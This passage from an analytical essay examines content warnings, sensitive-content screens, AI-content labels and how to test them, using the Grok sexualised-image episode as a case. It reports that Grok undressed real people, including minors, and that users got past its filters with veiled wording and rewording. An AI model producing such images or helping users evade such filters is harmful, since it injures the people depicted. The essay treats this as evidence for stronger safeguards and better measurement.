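The warning mentioned no victim and no consequence, whereas the most effective messages in the honeypot trials spelled out the legal risk.

In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for altering images on the social network X. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users soon asked it to undress people in photographs. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an estimate that it produced three million sexualised images in ten days, roughly 23,000 of them depicting children.

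xAI's first response was to restrict image generation to paying subscribers, which Nolan (2026) reported on 9 January. Days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), xAI said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", for subscribers too. It had moved from limiting who could ask to limiting what the product would make.

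Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia argues in its complaint, quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), that the subscriber limit "simply made that generation profitable". It also alleges that users could still make the images through a separate app and website after the block. WIRED had found sexualised fakes of famous women still on the platform in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA reports that users got round the limits with veiled descriptions. A filter that checks only the words of a request will miss these, so the product also has to check the finished picture before showing it.

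The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that explicit images of real people made without their consent are not allowed on its services, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also sued users, and in one complaint it called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*). That description hardly fits a case in which Grok undressed a singer when the user had only picked "spicy" from a menu.

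The states' claims are allegations, and the Grok episode was not an experiment. Nobody knows how many people the "spicy" warning deterred, and many people who sent requests on X may never have seen it. The evidence about refusals is stronger, since fakes kept appearing after a partial block. Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings that he had not yet seen proof that the new restrictions worked.

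A group of American attorneys general has demanded, among other things, that X users be able to control whether Grok can edit their content, according to the office of the Pennsylvania Attorney General. That would give control to the person in the picture instead of the viewer, but only for pictures she had posted on X. In a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, abusers had used yearbook and homecoming photographs. A general block on undressing real people in images would cover those as well.

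### When a screen is worth its cost

Where the viewer is the person at risk, a short formula shows whether a screen is likely to help:

benefit per viewer = s × h − a

Here s is the extra share of people who turn away because of the screen, h is the harm of seeing the content, and a is the harm from the screen itself, such as anxiety. Everyone who sees the screen experiences a, but only the people it turns away avoid h.

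Suppose seeing a picture causes 10 points of distress (h) and the screen turns away 15% of viewers, about the share who chose not to uncover a single blurred image in the Flinders experiments. Among 100 viewers, the screen prevents 150 points of distress. The screen is worthwhile only if it causes less than 1.5 points of distress per viewer, which is 15% of h.

That is probably too high, because some of the 15 would have scrolled past anyway, especially if the content was a video they had to start. If ten of them would have, s is 5%, and the screen's downside has to be less than 0.5 points.

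| Cost of the screen to each viewer (a) | Benefit per viewer if s = 15% | Benefit per viewer if s = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 points | −0.5 | −1.5 |

In the Flinders experiments, the screens alone raised anxiety about 30% as much as looking at the pictures did (0.39 standard deviations against about 1.3). By this rough estimate, screens would have to turn away 30% of viewers to prevent as much anxiety as they cause. In the mock feed, people left 29% of the screens in place, which would come close to that threshold if none of those people would have avoided the pictures without a screen.

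The estimate leaves out later effects. An upsetting picture can return as an unwanted memory, whereas anxiety about a screen probably passes quickly, so the true ratio may be more favourable to screens.

The people who turn away may also be those the picture would distress most. If it would have caused them 40 points of distress instead of 10, and 5% of viewers turned away, the screen would prevent 200 points per 100 viewers. It could then add up to 2 points of distress per viewer before doing more harm than good. Research on symptoms of depression and PTSD gives no sign that vulnerable people turn away more often, so a company would need its own evidence before assuming that they do.

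### Improving the screen

The simplest improvement is a brief description of the hidden content, which made people less likely to lift the screens that Simister tested. But in the second experiment in *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens*, most people still uncovered a single screen, and those who had read a description were as upset by the picture as those who had not.

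It is less clear how much detail a warning should give. Detailed warnings raised anxiety in the Flinders research, but they did better than vague ones on unwanted memories in the film trial that Setionago reports. For a single picture, a few words such as "burned hand" are probably enough.

Coping instructions may do more. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025) reports two studies. In the first, researchers trained participants to distract themselves from a picture or to reappraise it (think about it in a way that makes it less upsetting). Participants then saw unpleasant pictures, each after a screen with one of these instructions or none, and reported less distress when the screen had either instruction. In the second study, people randomly assigned to see a distraction instruction were less distressed than those assigned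 to see no instruction.

This is the best evidence so far that on-screen text can make the content that follows less upsetting. It is limited because people who have just read an instruction to manage their feelings may think they ought to report feeling better. Distraction also makes little sense for someone who clicked through the warning to find out what happened.

If the instructions work in real use, the formula needs another term:

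benefit per viewer = s × h + v × r − a

Here v is the share of people who look and r is the reduction in distress each of them feels. With h at 10 points, s at 5% and v at 85%, turning people away contributes a benefit of 0.5 points, and a one-point reduction for those who look adds 0.85. The screen could then add up to 1.35 points of distress per viewer, instead of 0.5, before it did net harm. Because most people look, reducing their distress by a tenth achieves more than persuading one person in twenty not to look.

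Some people need help more than they need a less graphic image. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* found that TikTok, Instagram and Tumblr all offered help resources after searches for common mental health terms, but that coded spellings, known as algospeak, got past moderation. A chatbot should be able to do better than a keyword filter, since it can use the whole conversation to work out what a coded word means.

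The message also has to arrive while the user can still change course. In the chatbot experiments, a notice before a political conversation reduced the chatbot's influence, while a banner above a flattering conversation had little clear effect, though the two differed in more than timing. For a picture, the best time is before the generator makes it, when the user can still change the request. For advice about a sick pet, it is before the user does anything irreversible.

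Showing a message less often can make it more useful. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which ten are risky. A notice under every answer would be relevant one time in a hundred. If the notice appeared under only eight of the risky answers and 40 harmless ones, it would be relevant one time in six. But the other two risky answers would carry no notice, and users might take that to mean they were safe. The walkthrough of mental health tools found a similar problem on Instagram, which covered harmful images inconsistently.

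### Comparing label designs

Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, tested ten labels on 911 people recruited online. Everyone saw eight social media images, four real and four made or altered with AI. A group of 81 people saw no labels, and everyone else saw one label design on all eight images. The designs varied in tone, colour, icon, position and detail, from a red "Deepfake" warning that covered part of the picture to a small "Made with AI" at the bottom. One had a panel of details based on Content Credentials, an open standard for recording how a picture was made.

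All ten labels made people more inclined to think that AI had made or altered the images. "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture did best, with an average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 and an effect size of about 0.45 compared with no label. Some participants weren't sure that "deepfake" meant AI was involved.

A high score on this measure has a drawback. Half the labelled images were real, so the most convincing label was also good at making people doubt genuine photographs. A participant who saw a similar label, with "Made with AI" and an icon on top of the image, said it made them consider that photos they had thought might be real were AI-generated.

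The labels made no detectable difference to whether people said they would like, comment on or share an image. Participants' scores were low to begin with, averaging about 1.7 out of 5 for liking and 2 for sharing, so they had little room to fall. With only 81 people in the unlabelled group, Gamage and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect.

People trusted the Content Credentials panel most, at 3.44 out of 5, but it was one of the weaker designs at conveying that AI was involved. Some participants found it had too much to read. People who trusted a label more also tended to trust the platform more (r = 0.73). A company that chooses the label users trust most could therefore end up with one that improves its reputation but informs people less.

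Wording mattered more in *Combating deepfakes* (Zheng, Gui and Ou, 2026), an experiment with 317 social media users in China. Concrete labels reduced engagement with deepfake videos and made people more inclined to verify them. Red labels increased the intention to verify only when the wording was concrete. These results compare one label with another, so a vague label may have no effect. People who intend to verify a video also may not do it.

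### Running a test that could show a benefit

A company that wants to know whether to cover the graphic pictures its generator makes could randomly assign users to three groups: no cover, a vague cover, or a cover with a short description and the offer of a milder picture. Each user should see only one version, because showing people both kinds of cigarette warning inflated the measured difference between them.

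The company can't compare all three groups by uncover rate, because one group sees the picture without a cover. It can instead count how many people in each group had the picture in view for at least a second, and ask a random sample how upset they felt then and two days later. The company would measure wrong decisions when testing a notice about chatbot errors, and false beliefs when testing an AI label, including false beliefs about pictures without a label.

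The company should decide in advance which outcome matters most and how large a difference would justify the cover. It can then work out how many people it needs. To compare the two covers on uncover rate, the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two uncover rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power). For a fall from 80% to 75%, the sum is

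n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take only about 290 people per group, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter.

A cover's effect on distress is harder to detect than its effect on clicks. If a cover stops an extra 5% of people from seeing a picture that would have raised their distress by 1.3 standard deviations, average distress across the group falls by only 0.065 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 3,700 people per group, even before subtracting any distress the cover itself causes. A university laboratory would struggle to recruit that many people, but a company with millions of users could do it easily.

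The test should run for several weeks so the company can see whether people start tapping through out of habit. A consent form that mentions graphic images also warns the group that sees them without a cover, so the company could instead ask users well beforehand whether they are willing to take part in research. It could leave out children and anyone who seems to be in crisis.

When companies test safeguards against weapon instructions or sexual fakes of real people, they should not leave a control group unprotected. They can refuse those requests for everyone and randomise only the message that comes with the refusal.

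### How clicks mislead

Companies can easily track how many people click to uncover an image, but a lower uncover rate can go with more harm. Suppose a picture would cause 50 points of distress to each of ten sensitive viewers and 5 points to each of 90 others. A vague cover makes 20 of the less sensitive viewers lose interest, while a specific one turns away only five viewers, all of them sensitive. If everyone else uncovers the picture, the vague cover has the lower uncover rate (80% against 95%) but results in more distress (850 points against 700).

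| | Vague cover | Specific cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who look | 80 | 95 |
| Distress prevented | 20 × 5 = 100 points | 5 × 50 = 250 points |

On clicks the vague cover looks much better, yet it prevents less than half as much distress.

The uncover rate can also change because the company covers different pictures. Suppose users uncover 80 of 100 covered graphic images, and the company then also covers 900 harmless pictures, of which users uncover 450. The uncover rate drops from 80% to 53%, although users see as many graphic images as before.

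If users can't continue until they press "I understand", everyone who continues has pressed it, including those who read nothing, so the click is almost no evidence that a user read the warning.

Refusal rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people ask an image generator for a fake sexual image of a real person, and it refuses them all. Then 400 reword the request and try once more, and 100 succeed. The company has refused 1,300 of 1,400 requests, or 93%, but one person in ten got an image, and there may be 100 victims. The company would see this only by counting the people who got an image, rather than the requests it refused.
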